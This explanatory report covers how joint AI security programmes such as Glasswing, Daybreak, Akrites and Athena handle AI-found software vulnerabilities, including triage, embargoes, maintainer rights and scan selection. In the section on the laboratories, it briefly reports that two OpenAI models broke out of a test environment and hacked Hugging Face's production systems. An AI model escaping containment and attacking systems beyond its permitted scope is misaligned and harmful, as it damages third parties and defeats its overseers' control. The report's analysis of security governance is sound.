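# How joint AI security programmes govern shared vulnerability reports

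## How a software vulnerability is reported, fixed and made public

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to cause harm, such as reading or altering private data or taking a system offline. By custom, the person who finds a vulnerability privately tells those who can fix it, then tells the public once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). For most of its history, CVD dealt with flaws that people found one at a time, by hand or with specialised testing tools. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in bulk. AI laboratories, technology companies, banks and foundations set up joint programmes to handle them, such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites and the US government's Gold Eagle, which inherited the CVD process and its compromises.

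### One flaw from discovery to repair

Much of the software involved is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and build on the code. Libparcel, an invented example, is a small open-source library that unpacks compressed files. A library is ready-made code that other programs include so that their authors need not write it again. Libparcel's maintainers are two volunteers who run the project and decide which changes go in. Their project is upstream, and everyone who ships or runs its code is downstream. Those downstream include the distributors that bundle thousands of open-source projects into versions of Linux, a cloud company, a hospital and a vendor. A vendor is a company that supplies a product and is responsible for fixing it. This one makes hospital scanners and copied libparcel into them four years ago.

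No one at the hospital has heard of libparcel, which is normal. Matt Caswell, executive director at OpenSSL, whose encryption library protects a large part of the world's internet traffic, pointed out in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (2026) that most technology companies know they use open-source software, but it is less clear that they know which projects they depend on.

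**Discovery.** A researcher notices that a malformed file can make libparcel run an attacker's instructions. This is still a finding, meaning a suspicion that nobody has checked. As far as anyone can tell, only the researcher knows about it. Every user of the library has been exposed since the mistake entered the code.

**Private report.** The researcher looks for the project's security policy, which should give a private contact. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, says in its guide *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* that clear policies are "few and far between". Where there is no contact, GitHub suggests posting a public message that mentions a security issue and asks for a private channel, but gives no details. The report should describe the impact, the affected versions and the code responsible, and include a working demonstration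 so that the maintainers can check the claim.

**Triage.** The maintainers acknowledge the report within a day or two, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, recommends in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. Then they decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, which OpenSSF defines as something that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. Anything else is an ordinary bug, a feature request or the software working as intended, and can go to the public bug tracker. The libparcel flaw qualifies as a vulnerability, so the maintainers and the researcher agree on an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a set date or event, often within 90 days.

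The flaw is now given two labels. The first is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a catalogue number that lets the hospital, the distributor and the scanner maker confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers, and can reserve one while the details are still secret. The second is a severity score from 0 to 10, usually calculated under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access or help from a user it needs, and how much damage it does. Suppose an attacker can send the malformed file over the internet, needs no account, and succeeds completely once somebody opens it. Under CVSS version 3.1, the flaw scores 8.8, which is rated "high"; "critical" starts at 9.0.

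The basic score does not account for how many people use the software, so the same flaw in an abandoned hobby project would also get 8.8. Some maintainers, including the team behind curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, do not publish CVSS scores. The curl team rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical instead. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team does not think it can do CVSS scoring well.

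**Fix.** The maintainers write and test a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. They work in private because an observant attacker could spot the flaw from a public test. This means fewer people look at the patch, and OpenSSF warns that it may fail to fix the flaw or may break something else. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, share this concern and so want most bugs handled in public. At this stage, a handful of people know about the flaw in libparcel, and every user is still exposed.

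**Early notice.** Most people get libparcel from a distributor rather than its maintainers, and the distributor has to build and test its own updated package. So the maintainers write to an embargo list, a restricted mailing list for organisations that need time to prepare (early recipients). OpenSSF puts the usual lead time at 1 to 30 working days. The notice includes the CVE identifier, a description, the affected versions, how the patch will be delivered and the publication date.

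Such a notice may carry a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a scheme that tells readers how far they may pass a document on:

| Marking | Who may see the document |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
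| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The marking does not encrypt the document and has no legal force of its own. It works because people who ignore it stop receiving documents. If the libparcel notice carried plain TLP:AMBER instead, each distributor could warn its own customers, and twenty early recipients could become several thousand. Even under the stricter marking, perhaps two hundred people now know about the flaw. Almost every user is still exposed, because early recipients normally prepare their updates during the embargo and release them when it ends. However, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sometimes arranges with a vendor for end users to install a protection before the public hears of the flaw, a step mentioned in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

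The maintainers release the fixed version on a Tuesday, so that users don't have to install an urgent update on a Friday evening. They also publish an advisory that explains the flaw. The CVE record becomes public, so anyone, including attackers, can now learn about the flaw.

**Installation.** Users who install the update on the day of publication are safe, but for everyone else the dangerous period begins that day. The hospital takes two weeks because it tests the update on its servers first. The scanner maker was not on the embargo list, so it learns of the flaw when the public does and needs three months to supply a fix. Some scanners never get the fix.

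### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the old lines allowed. OpenSSF says attackers can usually do this even when the source code is secret, and concludes that withholding details after the patch is released gives users a few extra days at most. In open-source software, the flaw can be exposed even earlier, when the fix is added to the public code before any announcement. GitHub uses the term "N-day" for a flaw that has been fixed upstream but not announced downstream. A fix made without an announcement therefore favours people who read code changes over most users, who wait for an advisory.

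Users who have not yet installed a fix may have little time before attacks begin. In July 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, with a CVSS score of 9.1. The security company Rapid7 later published a working demonstration of the attack. Within 24 hours, another firm, Defused Cyber, saw someone use that demonstration against its decoy servers, according to the training organisation SANS. Decoys record attempted attacks, so they don't show how many real servers were compromised. AI also lets people learn more from published fixes. Stenberg wrote that each time curl announces a batch of flaws, "an army of AI-using researchers" feeds them to models to look for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fixes.

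Secrecy, speed and breadth of notice therefore conflict. Telling more distributors before publication lets more users update on the first day, but every extra recipient could leak the information. In a passage that OpenSSF quotes as a warning, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, says it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who gets onto the notification lists. A longer embargo allows a better patch, but it also gives attackers more time to find the flaw while users are unaware of it and cannot protect themselves. Publishing quickly ends that risk but gives distributors little time to prepare updates.

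On 15 September 2026, the curl team received a report of an unusually serious flaw and confirmed it within hours. It could have released a fix almost at once, but it feared that moving that fast would introduce new mistakes. It therefore brought its next release forward by two weeks, to six weeks after the previous one rather than the usual eight. Like every embargo, this delay carried the risk that an attacker would find the same flaw before the fix was released.

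### What AI changed

The older process worked tolerably well because findings arrived slowly and two people seldom found the same flaw at the same time, but neither is reliably true any more.

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Caswell wrote, the number was "as high as 70". That was a peak; the project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the preceding 12 months, an average of roughly 34 a month. Only 43 of them led to a published CVE. Engineers still had to read and answer the rest, and Caswell notes that proving a flaw harmless is often harder than confirming a dangerous one.

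CVE counts have also risen sharply in other projects. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the Erlang programming language and related languages, went from one CVE in January 2026 to 80 in August, and its tools for processing them could not keep up, according to Janowski (2026), in *Our self() Defense*. Some of the rise came from inside the community, where two people, including the foundation's own security chief, had begun an AI-assisted sweep of its core software in the spring. The Linux kernel used to fix about 500 CVEs per release and was approaching 2,000 by September, according to a kernel maintainer's slide cited in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. Most were low-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers.

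For a while many of the reports were worthless, and the valid ones that followed are harder to handle. In an interview for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, dates the improvement to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Reports to the kernel's private security list seem to have improved a little earlier. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026) in early April, said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years before, then perhaps ten a week, with the increase entirely due to AI "slop". Since January it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope.

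Tarreau also described daily duplicate reports from different people using similar tools, which he said "never happened before". By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, had lost patience. In a post on 17 May, reproduced by GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he wrote that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" and that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug a month earlier. He partly blamed secrecy, because people who report to a private list cannot see one another's reports and so keep sending the same ones.

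The Linux kernel's revised documentation, *Security bugs*, requires anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters must still keep the reproducer, which shows how to trigger the bug, out of public view and give it to maintainers on request.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends beyond the kernel. Torvalds wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", which goes further than the evidence. Duplicates on the list show that many people run the same tools on the same well-known code, but they are weak evidence about flaws that only one person found, or about a neglected library that nobody else has scanned. An organisation with a stronger model than the public has may also be the only one that knows of its findings for some time, though it is hard to say how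 long. The security company AISLE reported a flaw to OpenSSL on 6 January 2026, and Anthropic independently reported the same one 63 days later. That is a single case, but both parties were well-equipped and well-intentioned, and an attacker who found the same flaw would not have reported it to OpenSSL.

Meanwhile, the number of people who can assess reports has not grown to match. According to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report to curl takes hours to days to assess, while a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix. If that holds elsewhere, a scanner that attaches a suggested patch saves maintainers less work than it appears to, since most of the work is deciding whether the problem is real and whether it matters. Downstream organisations also lack capacity. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had approached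 the company after AI models found vulnerabilities that the banks were "not equipped to fix".

Pooling tools and staff is a sensible response, but it concentrates the old dilemmas in one place. A researcher with one flaw and a maintainer with one project can settle matters by email. A programme that holds thousands of findings in other people's code needs rules, and four decisions matter most:

1. **What to scan.** A scan of a shared library can protect millions of people, and it also makes work for maintainers who may not have asked for it.

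2. **What to report.** Sending everything buries the maintainers. Holding back doubtful findings means that some real flaws stay open, known only to the programme.

3. **Whom to tell early.** Early recipients can protect their users sooner. The scanner maker in the libparcel example was nobody's early recipient, and its hospitals waited three months.

4. **When to publish.** The right date depends on how soon someone else will find the flaw and how quickly users can install the fix, and the programme has to choose it while knowing neither.

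## The joint programmes and who decides in them

Who makes these four decisions depends on who runs the programme. At least seven programmes appeared between April and July 2026. Two AI laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, give chosen organisations access to models, or less restricted versions of models, that the public cannot use. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, runs a shared response team. Software vendors such as Chainguard repair open-source code and build hardened versions of it.

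None of the joint programmes can make a maintainer accept a patch. But open-source licences let anyone publish a modified copy of a project (a fork), so a programme can fix the code without the maintainer and offer the fork to anyone willing to install it.

| Programme | Who admits members | What members give and get | Who does triage | Who decides which fix ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | Anthropic | They scan code and get a restricted model | Participants, at least in part | Maintainers |
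| Daybreak partner programme | OpenAI | They build security products and get model access | Probably the partners | Whoever maintains the software |
| Patch the Planet | OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits; projects volunteer | Maintainers give time and get expert help | Outside experts, with the maintainers | Maintainers |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation invites contributors; who approves them is unclear | They give engineers and a fee, and get benefits that depend on the fee | A shared response team | Maintainers, or Akrites if a package has no active maintainer |
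| Athena | Chainguard leads; admission rules are unclear | Terms unclear; the coalition produces patches and hardened versions | The coalition | Maintainers for the original, the coalition for its own version |

### The laboratories

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Anthropic chooses the organisations that take part, and they use Claude Mythos Preview to search software for flaws. By October there were at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A verified flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily fixed.

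Anthropic also widened access to Claude with reduced safeguards for security teams it had vetted. Safeguards make a model refuse some requests that could come from either a defender testing a system or a criminal attacking it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two more changes from the same month. One was OSS Scanner, which sends model-generated reports to open-source projects that opt in. Nobody reviews these reports before they are sent, so the maintainers have to triage them. The other brought Claude, through 11 security firms, to defenders of operational technology, the systems that control machinery in places such as factories and power stations. A coalition of competing companies would probably have needed longer to agree on any one of these changes.

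OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has an extra layer of partner companies between OpenAI and the end customers. Accenture, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM are among the companies that signed up to lead the scheme with OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Partners may build GPT-5.5 into the security products they sell, with the wider permissions that OpenAI calls Trusted Access for Cyber. Their customers benefit from the model but cannot use it directly. A hospital could therefore buy a scan from a partner, but OpenAI would decide who the partners are. OpenAI kept a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited release.

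In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits, experts help maintainers check findings and get fixes into the code. OpenAI reasoned that vulnerability reports, "on their own, do not protect anyone". More than 30 projects had committed to the scheme when ITPro reported on it, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. Because projects agree to take part before they receive any reports, the scheme avoids some of the friction that unsolicited reports cause. But it leaves out projects whose maintainers don't sign up, and those maintainers may have the least time to look after their code.

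The main argument for letting a laboratory run such a programme is that the tool is dangerous. A model that finds flaws for a bank will also find them for a thief, and only the company that operates the model can refuse the thief. But the same company then decides who may use the model to defend themselves. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said it had to fight the attack with an open-weight Chinese model, one that anybody can download and run, because safety filters made the American alternatives less useful. Anthropic's wider access for vetted teams partly addresses this problem, though a victim that had not applied before the attack would presumably still lack that access.

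Open-weight models also limit what a laboratory can achieve by restricting its own models. Christopher Robinson, who in June became chief technology officer of Akrites while keeping his post at OpenSSF, said in TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that open-weight models were giving "very good results". He thought the leading commercial models still had an edge in combining several flaws into one attack. There is therefore a good argument for laboratory control of the newest and strongest model, but it weakens as open-weight models catch up.

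### A shared response team

Robinson traces Akrites to a side effect of the laboratories' programmes. Organisations that gained access to strong models found dozens to thousands of suspected flaws in other people's code, but few had thought about what to do next. OpenSSF had identified the need for a shared incident response team four or five years earlier, but did not build one because the problem seemed less pressing at the time.

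The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding organisations. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft (with its subsidiary GitHub), Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, Citi and Vodafone.

The founders said in Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that participants would contribute engineers or pay for them. The terms now look stricter, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* reports that each member must lend one to ten engineers and also pay a fee. If that applies to all 19 founders, they will supply 19 to 190 engineers. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, is providing the initial funding.

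The Linux Foundation runs the core of the operation, and members' specialists work alongside it. Francis Perron, who works at the foundation, directs the response team, and the foundation has advertised for an engineer to look after the system that processes reports. In August Perron (2026) explained the team's approach on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, in a thread titled *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. By default, the team will check each finding, merge duplicates and have a patch ready before it discloses anything. It will make exceptions for projects that work differently, use the reporting channels that larger projects already have, and try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes.

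Akrites decides which findings reach the maintainers, when, and in what form, but the maintainers decide what to do with them. Robinson told TFiR that Akrites hands its reports to the upstream project, which determines "how it goes out the door". The Linux Foundation also promised that fixes would return to each project "on maintainers' terms".

It is less clear what happens when Akrites and a project's maintainers disagree. Suppose Akrites reports a flaw in libparcel, an invented library. The library's two volunteer maintainers think the flaw is harmless, Akrites's engineers think it is serious, and a member bank that uses libparcel wants a fix this week. Neither the launch announcement nor the open letter specifies who would decide, who sits on any governing board, whether members that pay more get more votes, or how a maintainer could appeal. The Linux Foundation has published this kind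 of detail for at least one other programme, in *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which includes a charter and provides for a governing board that can amend it. An equivalent for Akrites would answer most of these questions.

Akrites was receiving reports before its platform was ready. About two months after the launch, Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that he had received thousands and estimated that 30% were duplicates. The platform builds on VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordinators developed in 2020, and adds language models to merge duplicates and draft patches. Engineers from member companies were then about to test it by auditing and attacking it. Robinson expected it to go live and start taking automated reports in September 2026. It is unclear whether it did. An undated Linux Foundation job advertisement,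 *Senior Site Reliability Engineer (SRE), Akrites*, describes the processing system as one the team is still deploying.

A foundation can more credibly claim to be neutral than a laboratory or a vendor, because it sells neither models nor repaired versions of the code. Robinson describes Akrites as a neutral international body and says he is talking to several governments, including the US government about Gold Eagle. He also prefers open-weight models for analysing findings, partly because using them avoids sending confidential details to a shared commercial service. If Akrites works that way in practice, it will depend less on the two laboratories among its founders.

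The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. It can be neutral between Google and Microsoft and still favour companies that use open-source software over the volunteers who write it. The companies have a legitimate interest in speed. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, said at the launch that the bank wanted to measure success by how many systems have a patch installed, rather than by whether somebody has published one. That measure is sensible for a bank, but it may put pressure on the volunteers.

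### When Akrites can step in

That worry has centred on the Linux Foundation's statement in the launch announcement that where a critical package "has no active maintainer", Akrites would act as "maintainer of last resort" so that fixes still reach everyone.

Eli Schwartz, writing from an address at the Linux distributor Gentoo, repeated a much harsher version in the thread that Perron later joined. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would take over any project that did not fix its software "fast enough", instead of giving maintainers the financial support they had lacked for 20 years. Perez (2026), writing from an address at another distributor, Debian, asked where Akrites had said so. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied with the actual wording and pointed out that it covers only packages with no active maintainer.

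The correction was fair, but it left "active" undefined. Another participant, Sebastian Pipping, asked for an official answer on how many weeks without a fix, or without any change to the code, would make a maintainer inactive. Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux kernel maintainer, could only suggest that "perhaps" Akrites would use a method from an article on Alpha-Omega's website. The founders' open letter adds to the uncertainty by setting a different condition, that a package has "no one maintaining it". Under that wording, libparcel would not meet the condition as long as one of its two volunteers remained, but under the announcement's wording it might if both took a long summer break.

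Shepherd (2026) raised a legal difficulty. An abandoned project keeps its copyright and its licence, which may allow anyone to publish a modified version, but not to use the project's name or present that version as the original. Akrites might then have to release a repaired libparcel under another name. Systems that look for updates to "libparcel" would not install it automatically, so Akrites would not achieve its purpose in stepping in, which was to get the fix to everyone.

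Some of the resentment has to do with the campaign against xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. Bachmeyer (2026) reminded the list that complaints that nobody was looking after the project had helped an attacker calling himself Jia Tan become a co-maintainer. Maintainers therefore have reason to be suspicious when strangers tell them that their project needs new management. Bachmeyer called Akrites's approach "incredibly hostile", but accepted that maintaining a separate, repaired version is a legitimate form of support and that distributors already do something similar.

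Demi Marie Obenour, to whom Bachmeyer was replying, gave the best reason for having some power of this kind. Companies need a guarantee that somebody will fix a flaw before attackers use it. Volunteers may refuse to give that guarantee even for good pay, and a team must be large enough to always have someone available while giving everyone time off. There may also be more fixes than even paid maintainers can review.

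The power seems justified for packages that really are abandoned, but Akrites should publish its test for abandonment and a notice period before it first uses the power. It would also help to know how much money will go to active maintainers. Rebecca Rumbul, who heads the Rust Foundation, a founding member, said Akrites promises them financial and full-time support, but the announcement gives no figure.

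### Vendors and their customers

Chainguard announced its coalition, Athena, less than two weeks before the Linux Foundation announced Akrites. Athena brings together about two dozen financial and technology companies. By the end of June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches across 500 open-source projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). That is roughly one patch for every ten findings, but many findings may be duplicates or false alarms, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much remains unfixed. The figures also do not include how many patches maintainers accepted.

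Athena is meant to be a clearinghouse that merges reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. It also plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the public learns of the flaws. Chainguard leads Athena, and it is unclear whether the other members could overrule it. Upstream maintainers can reject an Athena patch for their own code, but the coalition could still include the patch in the hardened version.

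A vendor's main advantage is that it already has engineers and paying customers who expect results. Athena had thousands of patches when Akrites was just starting. Fixes are also in short supply. Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said at the Akrites launch that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws confirmed in recent months had been patched. His company has a commercial interest in the problem, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is consistent with what happened at Chainguard, where banks brought in flaws they could not fix themselves.

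The objection is that a vendor has a conflict of interest if it can offer customers a repaired version while everyone else is still exposed, because that version is worth more the longer the embargo lasts. This is a reason to want outside checks on Athena's embargoes, but it isn't evidence that Chainguard has prolonged one. Mehran Farimani, chief executive of the software security company RapidFort, warned at the Akrites launch against splitting open source up "behind proprietary walls". He did not name Chainguard, and RapidFort has its own commercial interests. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, also said at the launch that coordinated fixing should leave "maintainers still in control".

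Project Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May with a commitment of $5 billion, is more openly commercial. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that its mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers whose open-source packages are at risk. Those customers can complain or take their business elsewhere, while an outside maintainer or a user who pays nothing has no comparable influence over the company.

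Large users would be in charge of the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA). FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector, announced on 26 June that it intended to form the alliance, and seven major financial institutions joined the announcement. The Linux Foundation's July 2026 newsletter describes the aim as sharing the work of fixing packages on which regulated industries depend. This could spare the institutions from each writing the same patch. The alliance's priorities will naturally be those of banks, so a library that matters mostly to hospitals or schools may have to wait for somebody else to fix it.

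NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance followed on 27 July with nearly 40 companies. It builds on Akrites and focuses on flaws in AI products and on open-source tools for protecting AI agents. NVIDIA argues that defenders need both open and closed models and should be able to choose between them, which is hard to reconcile with a system in which two laboratories decide who may use the best tools. Neither those laboratories nor Google were among the first members, and Muncaster could not find out why. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told him that the leading developers needed to be "at the table" and that the industry needed agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions.

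### The same companies in several programmes

Many of the organisations belong to more than one of these programmes, and some run one while helping to fund another:

| Organisation | Runs or leads | Also takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Glasswing | Akrites |
| OpenAI | Daybreak, Patch the Planet | Akrites |
| Microsoft | | Akrites, Open Secure AI Alliance |
| Google | | Akrites |
| Cisco | | Daybreak, Akrites, Open Secure AI Alliance |
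| IBM | Lightwell, with Red Hat | Daybreak, Akrites |
| Chainguard | Athena | Akrites |
| NVIDIA | Open Secure AI Alliance | Akrites |
| Linux Foundation | Akrites | Open Secure AI Alliance; OSERA through FINOS |

The programmes share more members than the table shows. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* pointed out that many of Akrites's founders were also members of Athena. Many Athena members also take part in Glasswing or Daybreak.

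Sharing findings can be useful. A bank might use Anthropic's model to find a flaw, send it to Akrites for checking, and learn that another member has already written a patch. The engineers will often know one another, and companies that pay for a shared team have some reason to send it their findings.

But overlap also means that the seven programmes do not provide seven independent checks. Anthropic helps to produce the large number of findings and helps to fund the team that sorts them. This need not bias anyone's judgement, but it makes it awkward for Akrites to tell Anthropic that its reports are poor or too numerous. A company in two programmes can also choose the one whose rules suit it better. If Akrites's engineers decided that a finding was not worth reporting, a member could take it to Athena instead. If both programmes held reports of the same flaw under different embargo dates,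 it is unclear which date would apply.

Several programmes may hold records of the same flaw, each with its own staff and mailing lists. This also adds to the risk of leaks that Akrites's founders warned about in their open letter.

Veli (2026) raised a related concern on the oss-security list that Akrites would fragment the community by duplicating the restricted list that already gives Linux distributors early notice. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, replied that the distributors' list is used only at the last stage, after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw, whereas Akrites starts with the raw findings. Perron agreed and said Akrites was already looking into working with the distributors.

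That answer does not cover Athena, which also collects raw findings, merges them and prepares patches. Chainguard had said it would work with the Linux Foundation on a shared response team, but the foundation did not mention Athena when it launched one. For now, a bank that belongs to both Akrites and Athena has to choose where to report a flaw in libparcel, and the two volunteers could hear about it from either or both.

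## Choosing which software to scan

Libparcel's two volunteers will hear from a programme only if somebody decides to scan libparcel. That decision depends on who owns the code and how important the programme thinks it is.

### Who has to agree

A company can scan its own code whenever it likes. Anthropic sells a tool for this, Claude Security, which runs on its Mythos 5 model and scans "code you own", according to a company statement quoted by SecurityWeek. Anthropic's *Claude Security* adds that the tool reads only the repository (the store of a project's code) that a customer gives it access to. It isn't always clear which code a company owns, though. A scan of the hospital-scanner maker's product, for example, would also cover its copy of libparcel.

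Scanning another company's closed-source software, whose code the public cannot see, requires that company's permission. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to such software only where Anthropic has "appropriate authorization" for security research, a phrase the policy does not define. Authorisation is usually a contract or a standing public invitation from the vendor, and a good one names the systems, the permitted tests and the dates. A bank that buys software normally gets the right to run it but not to take it apart, and in many countries probing someone else's live systems without permission is a crime. A bank that joins a programme therefore still needs each supplier's permission to have that supplier's products scanned.

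Open-source code is different because its licence already lets anyone read it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company spent six months scanning important open-source projects and found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers get a say later, because Anthropic's disclosure policy is not to send a project a large volume of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. Asking at this point is reasonable, since maintainers spend no time on a scan of public code but may spend hours on a report. But by then Anthropic may hold dozens of suspected flaws in a project whose maintainers have no time to deal with them.

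Anthropic gets maintainers' consent before using OSS Scanner, the service that sends projects unreviewed reports. Core maintainers apply through a public GitHub page. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that they can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and that they can pause the reports or leave.

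The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, scanned its own software with the projects' consent. Over three days in August 2026, it scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5, which it had access to as a Glasswing participant. Beforehand, 75 project committees wrote threat models setting out what each project promises to protect, whom it trusts and what it considers out of scope. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans using a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The foundation reasoned that AI-generated reports would arrive anyway, so it had better produce them itself, on terms the projects had set. This is probably the best arrangement so far, but it relies on a central security team, which libparcel doesn't have.

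### What curl got from opting in

Stenberg explains in his *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026 that the curl team joined OSS Scanner at the end of October because Anthropic had recently reported a high-severity flaw in curl. On 5 November, the team received an automated message with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the curl team's verdicts on the 45 reports. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs with no security significance, three were not bugs at all, and one suggested a patch that would have created the flaw it warned about. Plain bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year, partly because the team had recently raised its bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg still judged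 the reports to be of high quality, but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's own test of an early version went much better. Penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses, assessed 97 findings from 48 projects. 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. However, that test covered only findings the scanner had rated high or critical, and it had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. The scanner may well be reliable when it reports something serious, but a project that many people have already searched will mostly receive findings that earlier searches left behind.

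Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Another 25 findings, all rated low, then arrived days before a release. The team postponed them until after the release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 5 December 2026. He also acknowledged that if curl had not joined, somebody else would probably have found the first 45 and reported them separately.

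Stenberg had an earlier grievance about Glasswing. In the spring he signed a contract to use Claude Mythos Preview but never got access, and after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan for him. The scan found one vulnerability, as heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported. In a post of 11 May, quoted by bubbles.town, he concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Glasswing did reach curl, a foundational open-source project, but the people who knew the code best did not run the scan. Apache's experience suggests that this matters, since its projects' knowledge made the scans cheaper and the results more relevant.

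The May scan found almost nothing in curl, but by mid-November Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in the project for 2026. A scan that finds very little is weak evidence that the software has few vulnerabilities, particularly when a better model is due in a few months, so it is a poor reason to cross a project off the list.

### What makes a project worth scanning

OSS Scanner takes its main criteria from OSS-Fuzz, Google's older service for automatically testing open-source projects. These include exposure to remote attack, as with libraries that handle data from untrusted sources, and the number of users and dependents (other projects that rely on the code). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lists further factors, such as a project's age, how often it changes and which sectors rely on it. Brand-new projects do not usually qualify.

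Libparcel would score high on exposure, because it opens files that anyone can send. It would score lower on use in critical infrastructure, because the hospitals that run it don't know they do. Lists of critical software tend to miss libraries inside other products unless somebody has traced what each product contains.

Past flaws alone are a poor guide to which software to scan. A long record may mean that the code is weak, or that many capable people have examined it, as with curl. A library with no recorded flaws may never have had a serious reviewer. A programme that considers past flaws at all should weigh them against how much effort people have put into looking for them.

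The choice also depends on whether anyone can fix what a scan finds. Anthropic says OSS Scanner is for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of high and critical flaws. This spares overloaded maintainers more reports, but it also gives the fastest service to projects that are coping. Anthropic still scans other open-source projects, but has people check the findings before reporting them, which takes longer.

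Some programmes also use a number. The OpenSSF Criticality Score rates a project's influence and importance from 0 to 1. Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation fund that is helping to pay for Akrites, has used it alongside expert opinion and a Harvard census of open-source software to choose projects to support. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula:

score = (1 / Σα) × Σ [α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))]

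S is a signal, such as the number of dependents, T is its threshold, and α is its weight. The formula turns each signal into a fraction that reaches 1 at the threshold and goes no higher, then takes the weighted average. Because of the logarithms, a project's first thousand dependents add far more to its score than its next thousand.

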